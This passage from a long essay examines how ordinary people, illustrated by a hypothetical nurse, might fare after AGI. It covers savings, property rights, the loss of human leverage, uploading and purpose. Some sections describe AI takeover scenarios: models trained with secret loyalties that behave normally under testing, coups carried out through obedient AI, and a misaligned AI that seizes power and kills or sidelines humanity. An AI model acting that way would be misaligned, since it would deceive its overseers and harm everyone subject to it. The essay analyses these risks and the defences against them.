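The second depends on whether the rich would share and with whom. They could give away a small fraction of what they have at little cost, but they wouldn't have to. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) point out that developed countries already support many people whose work has little market value, especially the elderly. They consider private charity less secure, because it would last only as long as the rich kept expecting it of each other. Foreigners are in a weaker position in either case, since most government redistribution goes to people within the country.

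How people receive their share also matters. A universal basic income would give the nurse regular payments that a later government could cut. Under what Trammell and Ho call universal basic capital, she would own shares herself and keep receiving dividends wherever the companies moved. Both might pay her the same amount in the first year, but she would have more control over the shares.

Alexander concedes that before this growth arrives, people in the first industries that AI takes over might have "a very bad time", and that it might outlast their savings. If the nurse spent $30,000 a year, her $25,000 would last only ten months, and she would have nothing left to grow 100-fold. The people who most needed the boom would have had to sell their shares before it came.

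### Absolute and relative standing

People disagree about how bad it would be if the transition went well and everyone ended up a hundred times as rich, but a few people owned millions of times as much as the rest. Mowshowitz would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing while others owned galaxies. Alexander thinks a permanent gap between neighbours would mainly hurt people's pride, and that they can also earn status through art, courage or kindness. According to Mowshowitz, Patel thinks such inequality would be unjustifiable even if nobody lacked anything.

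One reader of Laine's essay argued that nobody could do much more with a planet than with half of one. Others replied that more wealth could buy a longer life or a better mind. If they are right, differences in wealth could become differences in what people can think and feel, and would be harder to dismiss as a matter of pride.

Relative wealth also determines who gets things that nobody can make more of, such as a house on a particular beach. A person who becomes a hundred times as rich as she is today still can't buy that house if rival buyers become a million times as rich. The same is true of influence over politicians, although that depends on more than money. Alexander seems right that absolute wealth matters most for food, medicine and ordinary housing. His arithmetic is less useful for understanding what happens to people who would have to leave places they love because others could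 outbid them.

### Would property rights survive?

All these calculations assume that a share bought in 2026 would still entitle its owner to something after the singularity. Mowshowitz agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but doubts several premises they don't state. Their conclusion holds only if humans remain the main owners of capital, make sensible decisions among much cleverer machines, and have their claims respected without limit. If AI systems could own property, he expects they would invest better than people and end up with nearly all of it, even without breaking the law.

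Ownership depends on someone powerful being willing to enforce it. The Aztecs had plenty of gold, but the Spanish took it. An AI that had escaped human control would have no obvious reason to respect records of who owns which shares. Even a perfectly benevolent AI might not respect them, since it would have little reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth happened to exist when it arrived.

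In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, the programmer Fernando Borretti says he thinks owners would be in danger even if AI systems obeyed the state. Owners would contribute nothing, he says, once machines do all the work, including management and war. In a serious war, a government could seize every company overnight, and the same machines would keep running the factories.

The usual argument that governments won't seize people's wealth is that states which do so become poor, because people stop working and investing. Borretti answers that this is true only while people are needed, since an AI system would produce just as much for a new owner. This is a good answer about production, but it doesn't show that a government would want to seize everything. Its officials and their families would probably own shares too, and once the government had taken one group's wealth, everyone else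 would have reason to fear being next.

If property survives, it will most plausibly be because the existing system carries over. Companies currently try to build AI systems that serve their users and obey the law. If they succeed, a new system would need the agreement of owners and officials, most of whom do well under the present one. A very fast transition would also leave them little time to design a replacement.

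People could lose their property even without a revolution. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain* describes a hypothetical group of nobles who make the laws so complicated that they can legally take everything from the others. An AI adviser with the wrong goals might do something similar to ordinary savers, who could not check the documents they signed.

Ownership would therefore be most secure in futures where humans keep control of AI and no one has both the power and the wish to reset who owns what. This makes shares in AI companies a less certain route to lasting wealth than they are in Trammell and Patel's model. There is also less reason to fear a permanent underclass, because the richest people might lose their wealth.

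### Should a person save?

The value of the nurse's savings would differ between the six futures described earlier.

| Future | What her savings would do for her |
|---|---|
| Extinction | Nothing |
| AI rule | Little, unless the AI systems respect human property |
| Rule by a few people | Something, for as long as the rulers allow it |
| Abundance with large inequality | A great deal, if she gets no other share |
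| Abundance widely shared | Little that she wouldn't have anyway |
| Slow change | What savings do now |

Large investment returns don't always make saving worthwhile. Suppose an extra dollar is worth a hundredth as much to someone a hundred times as rich. The nurse saves one dollar, which grows to $100 in a future that has a 20% chance of arriving. If redistribution has already made her a hundred times as rich by then, the $100 is worth about as much to her as one dollar today. Given the 20% chance, the saved dollar has an expected value of about 20 cents, so she would have done better to spend it now. If she gets nothing from redistribution and would otherwise be no richer than today, its expected value is about $20.

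Saving is therefore most useful as insurance against long unemployment and against a future in which wealth grows but isn't widely shared. For the nurse, this means having enough easily sold assets to cover several years without wages, and a modest stake in a wide range of companies that might benefit from AI. Owning a house would reduce what she needs to earn during the transition, though an ordinary house is a poor way to profit from automation.

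Trammell and Patel give very different advice to anyone who wants a noticeable share of the world's future wealth. They recommend joining or founding a private AI company and taking unusually large risks, even though people who do this will probably go bust. The nurse has good reason not to follow this advice, because she could lose her savings just before she lost her job and needed them most. Alexander sees little reason for people who are already comfortable to follow it either, because he doubts that going from hundreds of thousands of dollars to tens of millions would buy them much more than pride.

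Many people can't save at all, including most of the quarter of Americans without any wealth and a much larger share of people in poor countries. If their work lost its value, they would depend almost entirely on what others chose to share or could be made to share.

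## Who would hold power, and how everyone else would fare

Whether the nurse gets a share of the new wealth depends on who holds power and what makes them listen to her. Rulers have always needed ordinary people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) traces much of what modern states do for their citizens to this need. States funded schools to get skilled workers and extended political rights to get motivated soldiers. Governments also rely on most people to obey the law and pay their taxes voluntarily, because they don't have the means to force everyone.

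If machines replace people in all three roles, this leverage disappears. Imagine a ruler who cares only about money and collects 100 units a year, 80 of which depend on people's work. The people threaten a general strike. If crushing it would cost him 50, he would concede up to 50 to prevent it. Now suppose machines do most of the work and the policing. If a strike would cost him only 5 and crushing it only 2, he would concede no more than 2.

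Growing wealth would make generosity cheaper for him, as it would for the oligarchs in Scott Alexander's essay, but nobody could make him pay.

Elections don't fully replace this leverage, because a vote only has force if officials count it honestly and soldiers obey the winner.

### How far the comparison with oil states goes

Some governments already depend little on their citizens. Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" if its government is funded mainly by outside income, such as oil revenue, instead of taxes. Kulveit and colleagues note that these governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, while citizens who pay no tax participate less in politics. They expect something similar in a state funded by AI profits.

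The comparison with oil-rich states is too reassuring in one respect. The ruler of an oil-rich or even a totalitarian state still needs people to guard him and staff his security services, and they can disobey or overthrow him. A government with automated police and soldiers wouldn't have this problem.

In another respect it is too gloomy. Norway was already a democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. Strong institutions can evidently survive large revenues that citizens didn't earn, although Norway still needs its people to work and defend the country.

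Oil states also show that being useful doesn't guarantee good treatment. In Qatar, foreigners make up most of the population and do most of the work, but the state reserves its most generous benefits for the small minority who are citizens. If AI produced the wealth, a nurse's living standard might likewise depend more on her citizenship than on her skills.

### If a small group seizes control

A coup normally needs the help of many people, any of whom can refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could make such helpers unnecessary.

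The most open way to seize power with AI is to make AI systems obey a leader instead of an institution. A president might replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that follow his personal orders. Each replacement could look like an efficiency measure, and nothing would seem wrong until he lost an election and ordered the systems to keep him in office.

Someone with less official power could use AI systems with secret loyalties. An executive at an AI company might have a model trained to behave normally in every test but to serve her when she gives a signal. If the army and several ministries then adopted the model, she would have agents inside all of them. AI systems increasingly help build their successors, so the loyalty might also pass to later models without further effort from her.

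A small group could also have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, cyberwarfare or designing weapons. If the group could use that AI to defeat the government, it wouldn't need to infiltrate it. The acceleration of AI research makes this more plausible because it would widen the leader's advantage.

It's unclear which group would gain power. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the recommended scenario has the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. One reader objected that it leaves out the possibility of a US government takeover of the AI companies, although politicians would have strong motives for one. Officials might therefore seize control of a company's systems before its leaders could use them.

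Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that if better software alone produces a fast and sustained intelligence explosion, the country or company in control could gradually turn into something like a world government. It might not need to fight its rivals, because it could outgrow them. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a country that captured a thousandth of that output would have a million times as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun.

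Forethought also lists ways to make coups harder. Developers could train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and could restrict access to them, even for senior executives. Armed forces could buy AI from several suppliers, and several branches of government could oversee its use. Buying from several suppliers is a good defence against secret loyalties, since a plotter would have to corrupt more than one company. It is less useful against a president who can order all the suppliers to make their systems obey him. Training AI to obey the law has a similar weakness, because a leader who controls the legislature can change the law first.

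Plotters might also lose control of their own coup. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that anyone who attempts such a coup has to trust AI systems with enough force to overthrow a government, and can't easily use people to keep those systems in check. If the systems had goals of their own, they could keep the power for themselves.

If the coup succeeded, the nurse's position would depend mostly on the rulers' goodwill. They would not need her work, and no court could enforce her rights against them. They might still treat her well, since it would require almost nothing of them and many people enjoy being popular. But people who are willing to seize power by force are probably less kind than average, and they may hate particular groups. Past persecutions needed thousands of participants, and some victims survived because one of those participants warned or hid them,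 which might not happen if machines replaced the participants.

Citizenship could help her if the rulers favoured their own nation. People elsewhere would depend on what their governments had negotiated in advance. Forethought points out that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control essential parts of the supply chain for advanced chips. Factories and chipmaking equipment take a long time to build, so these countries would have considerable bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion, but much less once the leader could make everything itself.

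The leading country might have its own reasons to agree. Forethought argues that the United States should prefer a guaranteed 80% of an enormous amount to an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of nothing. This argument is good only while the United States is unsure of winning.

### If people lose influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control of society even if nobody plotted against them and every AI system did what its users asked. Their argument has six premises:

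1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward harmful results, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
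5. The systems affect each other, so a problem in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift away from what people want, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence events, and may even be unable to keep themselves alive.

People influence what the economy produces without trying to, by spending money. Shops sell coffee because customers will pay for it, and most customers have money because they work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, so most production follows what people want to buy. If AI systems earned and spent most of the money, production would follow their purchases instead.

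Cultures depend on people too. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, which has limited the harm such ideas can do. AI systems could keep spreading an idea no matter how many human followers it destroyed.

Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians compete for their votes and protect their pensions. They are perhaps the best counterexample to the claim that people lose influence when they stop working. But they live among workers who expect to retire themselves, under governments that need those workers, so we can't tell from their example how secure pensions would be if nobody's work mattered.

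There is already some evidence that AI could worsen existing faults. Companies test versions of their products to find which ones hold people's attention longest, and this has made some online content more addictive. AI could search for people's weaknesses much more thoroughly. Problems also spread between social systems. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to influence laws and public attitudes to smoking.

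Attempts to fix one system can weaken another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and use the money to pay everyone an income. In AI Futures Project's scenario, a "Citizen's Dividend" like this helps to make the average person about 200 times as wealthy during the 2030s. Kulveit and colleagues warn that such payments also reverse the usual relationship between a government and its citizens. A government funded by the nurse's taxes needs her cooperation, but once she relies on its payments for her income, she is the one who needs its approval.

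Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but control a shrinking part of the world, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet even basic needs. Relative disempowerment could look like success, with crime falling, public services improving and elections continuing, even as politicians rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what existing laws mean.

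People could become poor in absolute terms if AI systems outbid them for land and energy. If a nurse's income rose fivefold while the prices of food, housing and electricity rose tenfold, she could buy only half as much of them as before. Firms might also stop making goods for human customers and abandon the supply chains that people need.

However, a government could prevent this by reserving a small amount of land and energy for people. People would become destitute only if nobody with power was willing to do even that. The premise therefore also depends on an assumption about the motives of those in charge, which the loss of human influence alone doesn't justify.

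Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the whole argument as technologically deterministic. He objects that, in that argument, feedback loops only make the problem worse and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. People respond to what they believe is coming as well as to what has already happened. If customers expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money, which can make even a sound bank fail. Fear of losing control to AI could similarly provoke strikes, new political movements or bans long before the loss occurred. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a social upheaval caused by the expectation that a technological singularity is approaching.

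Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and that firms and states which kept people in charge would lose to competitors that didn't. This explains why resistance might fail but not how strong it would be, so Jedlička is right that they say too little about resistance. His criticism implies that the future is harder to predict, but not necessarily better, since a violent conflict over AI might give a small group an excuse to seize power.

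People also have limited time to resist, because a strike puts pressure on an employer only while the employer needs the strikers. People would have the most power to demand lasting guarantees before full automation, when many of them might still think they didn't need any.

In this future the courts still work, so the nurse's position depends more on rights she can enforce than it would after a coup. That favours owning shares over receiving a basic income. But if AI systems write laws too complicated for people to understand, she may need another AI system to tell her what she can claim. Her citizenship would matter too, because countries would probably adopt AI at different speeds and share its profits differently. Being useful might protect her for a while if the law required a human to supervise certain tasks.

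### If AI systems rule for their own ends

The AI researchers Nate Soares and Paul Christiano have had the best-known debate about whether AI systems with goals of their own would let people live if they took control. They argued in online forum posts and comments, so both rely on rough estimates and analogies.

Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would have no reason to leave useful matter and energy alone. It could burn plants, animals and people for energy, and the Sun holds far more. If the AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze. The AI might also find it easier to kill people than to watch them forever in case they built a rival superintelligence.

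Soares also rejects the idea that the AI would keep people as trading partners, because once it could rearrange matter well enough, it could turn their atoms into something more useful to it. He compares people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the car was invented. The remaining horses are kept because some people like them, and an AI would likewise have to care about people to keep them. He thinks making it care even slightly is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

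Christiano replied below the post that Soares should have considered how much an AI would lose by sparing people. He guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only about one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. Even a very weak preference for keeping people alive would outweigh gains this small. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting nature and many other things that don't benefit them directly.

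But Christiano still thinks that an AI takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. He considers three causes more likely than indifference:

- Rival AI systems might fight each other. A delay of a few days costs little in the long run, but it could decide a war, so each side might seize resources that people need to survive.
- A relatively weak AI might kill many people while taking over, either to carry out a threat or because it had no other way to stop them from fighting back.
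- An AI might have a particular wish that conflicts with human survival, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre.

In the first two cases, most of the danger comes during the struggle for power. People who survived it would have better prospects, because an AI whose power was secure would have less to gain by killing them.

Soares replied that he doesn't expect long fights over resources, because a single AI could probably gain a decisive advantage quickly. He added that his post was only about an AI that doesn't care about humans at all. He accepts that an AI might care a little about "something kinda like humans", but thinks it might then build its own improved version of humanity and get rid of the original.

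They continued the argument under another of Soares's posts, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Christiano's main evidence for slight kindness is that humans, the only highly intelligent species we know, have some concern for weaker creatures. Soares doubts that this concern would produce good results. He thinks people with the power to grant an alien species its wishes could easily ruin it, much as a teenager might ruin her life if she could permanently commit to a foolish philosophy. Christiano answers that well-meaning people would ask the aliens what they wanted and notice that they didn't want to die.

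A commenter on the same post suggested that an AI that thought about its values for long enough might see no reason to favour existing people over better beings it could create. Another replied that an AI with some kindness would foresee this and avoid revising its values in any way that led to a result it found horrifying. Both views are plausible, and nobody knows which is right because nobody knows how an AI would revise its values.

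Competition could also eliminate AI systems' slight kindness to people. A contributor to *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* suggests that if AI systems build and compete with many generations of successors before they learn to cooperate, those that devote no resources to people may gradually replace those that do. But this would require kindness to use enough resources to affect the competition, and Christiano's figures suggest that in peacetime it would use very few.

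Christiano's argument about resources is more convincing than his argument about kindness. His figures show that a secure AI would lose very little by sparing people, so its need for resources is a poor reason to expect certain death. But the AI would still need a motive to spare them, and human kindness is weak evidence about minds that come from a different process, because humans are only one intelligent species.

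Other participants were also unsure. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* first estimated that a misaligned AI that had taken over would have a 50% chance of killing more than 99% of people, and a one in three chance of killing everyone. The commenter later lowered the estimates to about 40% for killing more than half of humanity and 20% for killing more than 99%. These numbers don't count people as killed if they live out a normal lifespan without treatments for ageing.

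The definition matters, because an AI could spare people in very different ways.

| What the AI might do | What it would mean for the nurse |
|---|---|
| Leave people a self-governing society on Earth and take the resources of space | She could live well, but people would have no say over the rest of the universe |
| Let everyone live out a normal lifespan without new medicine | She would have about as many years as she expects now |
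| Keep some people in a zoo, or on an asteroid it has turned into a computer | She might not be among them |
| Store a record of her brain and perhaps run it later | She would survive only if the copy counts as her |
| Keep people because it slightly enjoys having power over them | She might prefer to die |

Forethought describes the first of these as a possible result of partly successful alignment. If developers fail to control an AI but do give it some concern for humanity, it might take over without violence. It could leave people all the sunlight that reaches the Earth and still have almost all the Sun's energy.

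The last possibility comes from a commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, who asks why an AI with a trace of human kindness couldn't also have a trace of human cruelty. Christiano accepts that an AI might have preferences about people that conflict with their own, and claims only that complete indifference is unlikely. His argument is less comforting than it first appears, because an AI that cares about people in the wrong way could be worse for them than an indifferent one.

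Under AI rule, citizenship would mean nothing unless the AI had some reason to respect human law. People's usefulness could matter briefly, while machines still needed them for construction and repairs. People couldn't enforce any rights against a superintelligence, so almost everything would depend on its goodwill, which would depend on how its developers had trained it. During a struggle for power, people's survival might also depend on whether they lived near a data centre, a power station or a battlefield.

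### Legal and voluntary limits in late 2026

Coups are illegal almost everywhere, but the law depends on people willing to enforce it. In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, external auditors and board oversight, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The European Union's AI Act is binding and bans some practices, such as social scoring, but it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Many of its rules for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 or later, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

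None of these measures requires governments to keep people in their armies, gives citizens a share of control over the most capable AI, or guarantees them an income if their work loses its value. The rules for space have a similar gap. Forethought notes that the United States is very permissive about private companies extracting resources there, and that it is still unclear which private uses the Outer Space Treaty forbids.

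## Uploading, altered desires and purpose

A long life, wealth and secure rights are good for the nurse only if she is the one who receives them. Some of the technology that could provide them might also replace her with a copy or change what she wants. If she stays as she is, there may be nothing that anyone needs her to do.

Chalmers sees four possibilities for humans in a world with superintelligence. They could die out, live apart from the machines, live among them as inferiors, or become superintelligent themselves. He prefers the last because living among the machines as inferiors would make human lives less significant, and might be unworkable because the machines would think so much faster than people. In the long run, he expects that people who want to keep up will have to leave their biological brains behind and become uploads, which are software copies of their minds.

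### How a brain could become software

Many people expect the first workable method of uploading to be one that destroys the brain. Technicians would freeze the brain, cut it into thin layers, record the neurons and connections in each layer, and build a computer model from the record. A gradual method would use tiny robots. Each robot would attach itself to a neuron, learn to imitate it, take over its work and move on to the next, until no biological neurons were left. A sufficiently detailed scanner could copy a brain without damaging it, but in 2010 Chalmers did not expect one soon.

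Human uploading is far beyond present methods. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring map alone doesn't show how the connections change as the brain learns.

People who die before uploading is possible might have their brains frozen for later scanning, though nobody knows whether freezing preserves enough information. Chalmers also suggests that a superintelligence might reconstruct a dead person from medical scans, videos and writings.

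### Would the upload be conscious?

An upload that behaved like the nurse but felt nothing would be no use to her. Some philosophers think that only living things can be conscious. Functionalists think that anything with the right internal organisation can be, whatever it is made of. Chalmers agrees with the functionalists. He admits that nobody understands how silicon could produce consciousness, but points out that nobody understands how neurons produce it either.

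His main argument assumes that a computer can reproduce everything a neuron does. Surgeons replace the nurse's neurons one at a time with perfect electronic substitutes. Each substitute sends the same signals as the neuron it replaced, so she behaves exactly as she would have done anyway, and says that she feels fine. There are three things that could happen to her consciousness:

- It might vanish suddenly. One replacement would then have to switch it off, and the surgeons could divide that replacement into smaller and smaller steps. In the end, a tiny part of one neuron would make the difference between full consciousness and none.
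- It might fade. Halfway through, she might see only in black and white while sincerely describing the colours of a sunset. She would be badly wrong about her own experience, although her reasoning worked as well as ever.
- It might stay as it was.

Chalmers finds the first two possibilities very hard to believe and concludes that the finished upload would be conscious. He thinks consciousness depends on how a system is organised, so a simulation can have it, just as a simulated computer really does compute. Some properties, such as the wetness of a rainstorm, don't carry over to a simulation.

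The argument is most open to challenge where it rejects fading. Some people who go blind through brain damage insist they can still see, so people can be badly wrong about their own experience. But these patients also bump into furniture, while the half-replaced nurse would pass every test. The two sides disagree about whether someone could be this wrong without it affecting her behaviour, and no behavioural test could settle that. Chalmers expects most people to accept that uploads are conscious once they have friends and relatives with partly electronic brains. He is probably right, but people would accept it even if it were false, because their friends would act the same either way.

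### One scan, two people

A conscious upload might still not be the nurse. If someone killed the nurse, she would be dead even if she had a twin with exactly the same thoughts.

Suppose a scanner copies the nurse's brain without harming it while she is under anaesthetic. Two women wake up, and both remember going to sleep as the nurse. One is in her old body, with about forty years to live. The other is software, in a comfortable virtual world, and could live for thousands of years. In another version, the nurse's body dies during the scan and only the upload wakes up. Whether the nurse gets the long life depends on which theory of personal identity is correct.

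| Theory | Both women wake up | Only the upload wakes up |
|---|---|---|
| Biological: a person survives only if her brain or body does | The nurse is the woman in the bed, and someone else gets the long life | The nurse is dead |
| Psychological: a person survives if her memories and character continue in the right way | Both women have a claim to be the nurse, but they can't both be her | The nurse gets the long life |
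| Closest continuer: a person survives as whoever is most closely related to her | The nurse is the woman in the bed | The nurse gets the long life |
| Fission: what matters is continuity, which can branch | The nurse survives as both women in the way that matters | The nurse gets the long life |
| Further fact: physical and mental facts don't settle who survives | Unclear | Unclear |
| Deflationary: there is no deeper fact about survival to find | The nurse has reason to care about both women's futures | This is nearly as good for her as ordinary survival |

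The psychological theory has trouble with the first version because if both women were the nurse, they would also be the same person as each other, yet they have different experiences from the moment they wake. The philosopher Derek Parfit avoided this problem with the fission view, by arguing that being the same person isn't what matters. The closest-continuer theory avoids it too, but makes the upload's identity depend on whether the original body is still alive.

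Chalmers gives a strong argument on each side. When both women wake up, it seems natural to say that the one in the bed is the nurse and keeps her savings and her friends. If the upload isn't the nurse while the original body lives, it is hard to see why killing that body would make the upload her.

The argument for survival starts with gradual replacement. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of the nurse's brain each month for 100 months. No single operation seems to kill her, and if none does, she survives them all. The surgeons could then shorten the replacement to a year, an hour or a few seconds, when it would be almost the same as destroying the brain and starting the copy at once. An opponent can answer that the intermediate stages matter, just as a ship remains the same ship when its owner replaces its planks one by one, but a replica from another yard is a new ship.

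Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading, because it could preserve an unbroken stream of consciousness. He leans towards thinking they would also survive destructive uploading, but he would hesitate before trying it.

Old people may not be able to wait for the safer method. Suppose destructive uploading is available today, gradual uploading will be available in ten years and certainly preserves the person, and both lead to equally long and good lives. The nurse's patient in her mid-eighties, with an 8% yearly risk of dying, has a 43% chance of living another ten years. Ignoring the ordinary years she would give up, she should upload now if she thinks she has more than a 43% chance of surviving the upload. The thirty-year-old colleague has a 99% chance of living long enough, so she should almost certainly wait. On the deflationary view, there is no hidden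 fact about whether they would survive, and each would instead ask how much she values a future that only a copy will experience.

### When wants can be edited

If survival depends on memory and character, a large enough change to the nurse's mind could end her life without harming her body. Chalmers thinks she would survive even a complete redesign of her mind if each stage was reasonably continuous with the one before. But the person at the end might want nothing that the nurse wants now.

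Technology already changes desires. People pay for drugs such as semaglutide (Ozempic) partly because they weaken the desire to eat. A superintelligence might develop similar drugs for ambition, jealousy or loneliness, and edit the genes that influence these traits in the next generation. It could also tailor arguments and entertainment to each person.

An AI that serves what people want faces a feedback problem, because its actions also change what they want. A majority might approve each change after careful thought, and the AI might carry out their wishes perfectly, yet after a hundred changes people could have values that everyone at the start would have rejected. Inborn tendencies have so far limited this drift, because each generation is born with much the same appetites and capacity for affection, even as fashions and ideologies change. If people can edit those tendencies too, there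 may be nothing left to limit the drift.

A simple model shows how much the pull matters. Let *x* be the distance between people's wants and today's, measured along a single line, and suppose that

*x*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *k*)*x*ₜ + *ε*ₜ

where *ε*ₜ is a random change with a typical size of 1 and *k* is the strength of the pull. If *k* is 0.1, the typical distance levels off at about 2.3. If *k* is 0, it grows with the square root of the number of steps, reaching 10 after 100 steps and 100 after 10,000. Real wants vary in many ways at once and may not drift at random, but without any pull there is no reason to expect them to stay close to where they began.

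One reply is that a well-designed AI would foresee the drift and wouldn't treat people's latest wishes as final. It could distinguish ends from means. For example, someone who stops despising foreigners after meeting some has learned something about them, and may still have the same ultimate ends. The AI could welcome that kind of change while protecting those ends.

People often can't say which of their desires are ends in themselves, and some sincerely wish to change them, such as a believer who prays to become less selfish. An AI that refused to help her would be overruling her for the sake of what people wanted earlier. The goal of an AI that pursues whatever its users intend therefore changes as their desires change. An AI that pursues what is good for people needs a standard that doesn't simply follow their current desires.

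### Does edited contentment count?

Suppose the nurse has lost her job to a machine and can't afford her flat. The government offers her a tiny room and a treatment that will make her love living there. The treatment costs less than the flat, and afterwards she is sincerely delighted.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes an extreme version of this bargain, in which engineers build a mind that wants at least fourteen stars to exist, a desire that takes no resources to satisfy.

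The best-known argument against judging a life by how it feels comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank, believing it was real. He thought we would refuse to plug in because we want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it. He also imagined a machine that would turn its users into whoever they wanted to be, and doubted that anyone would use it and then plug into the first machine.

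People who think only experience matters can answer that we refuse to plug in because we are attached to the lives we already have. Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by asking students to imagine learning that they had lived their whole lives so far inside such a machine. About half chose to stay, whether he told them nothing about their real lives or told them that in reality they were rich artists in Monaco. Attachment to the familiar probably explains part of the reluctance to plug in. But the choice to stay may also reflect loyalty to friends inside the machine, so it doesn't show that people care only about experience.

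The treated nurse differs from someone in the tank because nobody deceives her. She knows she lives in a tiny room, and she really gets what she now wants. Someone who believes a good life consists of getting what one wants can object to the tank, since its user wanted to write a novel and hasn't written one. It is harder to object to the treatment on those grounds.

Parfit invented a case to challenge the belief that satisfying people's desires makes their lives better. A drug gives no pleasure, but its users wake every morning with an overwhelming desire for another dose, which is always available. Each dose satisfies a strong desire, yet few people would think the addiction had improved their lives. Parfit suggested counting only preferences about one's life as a whole, and most people would prefer a life without the drug. His solution works only if nobody edits those preferences too.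 Shulman and Bostrom note that some philosophers count only desires that a person endorses, but that engineers could probably design a digital mind to meet this requirement too.

Philosophers and economists already study a milder form of the problem, which they call adaptive preferences. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distrusted wants that shrink in this way without the person noticing, but thought better of people who deliberately train themselves to want less. The economist Amartya Sen cited a 1944 survey near Calcutta in which almost half the widowers, but under 3% of the widows, described their health as ill or indifferent. Sen thought the widows complained less because they had got used to hardship, and argued that we should ask what people are able to do and be, as well as how satisfied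 they are.

Defenders of satisfaction reply that nobody chooses the upbringing that formed her wants, so a desire's origin can't by itself disqualify it. They can add that people with serious disabilities often report high satisfaction, and that dismissing this as mere adaptation would be arrogant. The philosopher Chris Heathwood argues that satisfying a strange or harmful desire can be good for a person in itself but bad for her overall, if it prevents her from satisfying others. On his view, the nurse's delight in her room counts in full, and the treatment harms her only if she would otherwise have had a more satisfying life.

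This is convincing when the tiny room is the best anyone can offer her. But suppose the government could easily afford the flat, and she would have been just as satisfied there without any treatment. If only satisfaction matters, the two outcomes are equally good. Anyone who thinks the flat is better must also value something else, such as the wants she had before the treatment or her freedom to have friends to stay. Her consent would mean most if she gave it before the treatment, with the flat also on offer. Her approval afterwards would prove little, because the treatment would have produced it.

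### Purpose when nothing needs doing

Bostrom, in *Deep Utopia* (2024), supposes that the transition to superintelligence goes well and asks what people would then live for. In his review, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) explains that the book distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. In "shallow redundancy", machines do all the paid work. Agatonović (2025) points out that work has traditionally been a means of self-realisation, so a nurse would lose more than her income. But she could still exercise to keep fit or study to learn Italian. Bostrom thinks societies could largely solve the problem of shallow redundancy by teaching people to enjoy leisure, including art, sport, nature and conversation.

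"Deep redundancy" would take away the practical reasons for those activities too. While the nurse slept, tiny robots could condition her muscles and brain editing could teach her Italian. The Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom* summarises Bostrom's view that an "exoskeleton of instrumental necessities" gives our lives their structure. Without it, people would have to find other reasons to do things.

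The Independent describes his answer as "five rings of defence" against futility. The first three are pleasure, richer experience, and activities people enjoy for their own sake. Enhanced minds might, for example, find as much beauty in quantum physics as most people now find in music. The other two are sources of purpose.

An artificial purpose is a goal that someone adopts in order to have something to strive for, such as climbing Everest on foot when a machine could carry them up. A friend can also give someone such a goal, and Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* mentions this "gift of purpose". If the friend sincerely wants the recipient to reach the goal by their own efforts, the recipient can't hand the task to a machine.

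Other purposes come from ties people already have, which Bostrom calls "sociocultural entanglement". A machine might bake a better birthday cake than the nurse could, but it wouldn't be one she had made herself. Keeping up a tradition or honouring one's ancestors may also depend on personal effort.

Johnathan Bi, who interviewed Bostrom, raised the case of an AI that is better than any human parent at changing nappies, teaching and giving emotional support. Bi would bet that most parents still wouldn't hand over their role completely, and Bostrom agreed that relationships are among the more plausible sources of lasting purpose. But if the AI really were better at everything, a parent who refused its help would deprive the child of better care, unless the child needed that particular parent. Similarly, if machines made fewer fatal mistakes than a nurse, she would endanger her patients by insisting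 on treating them, but she could still keep a patient company if he wanted her there.

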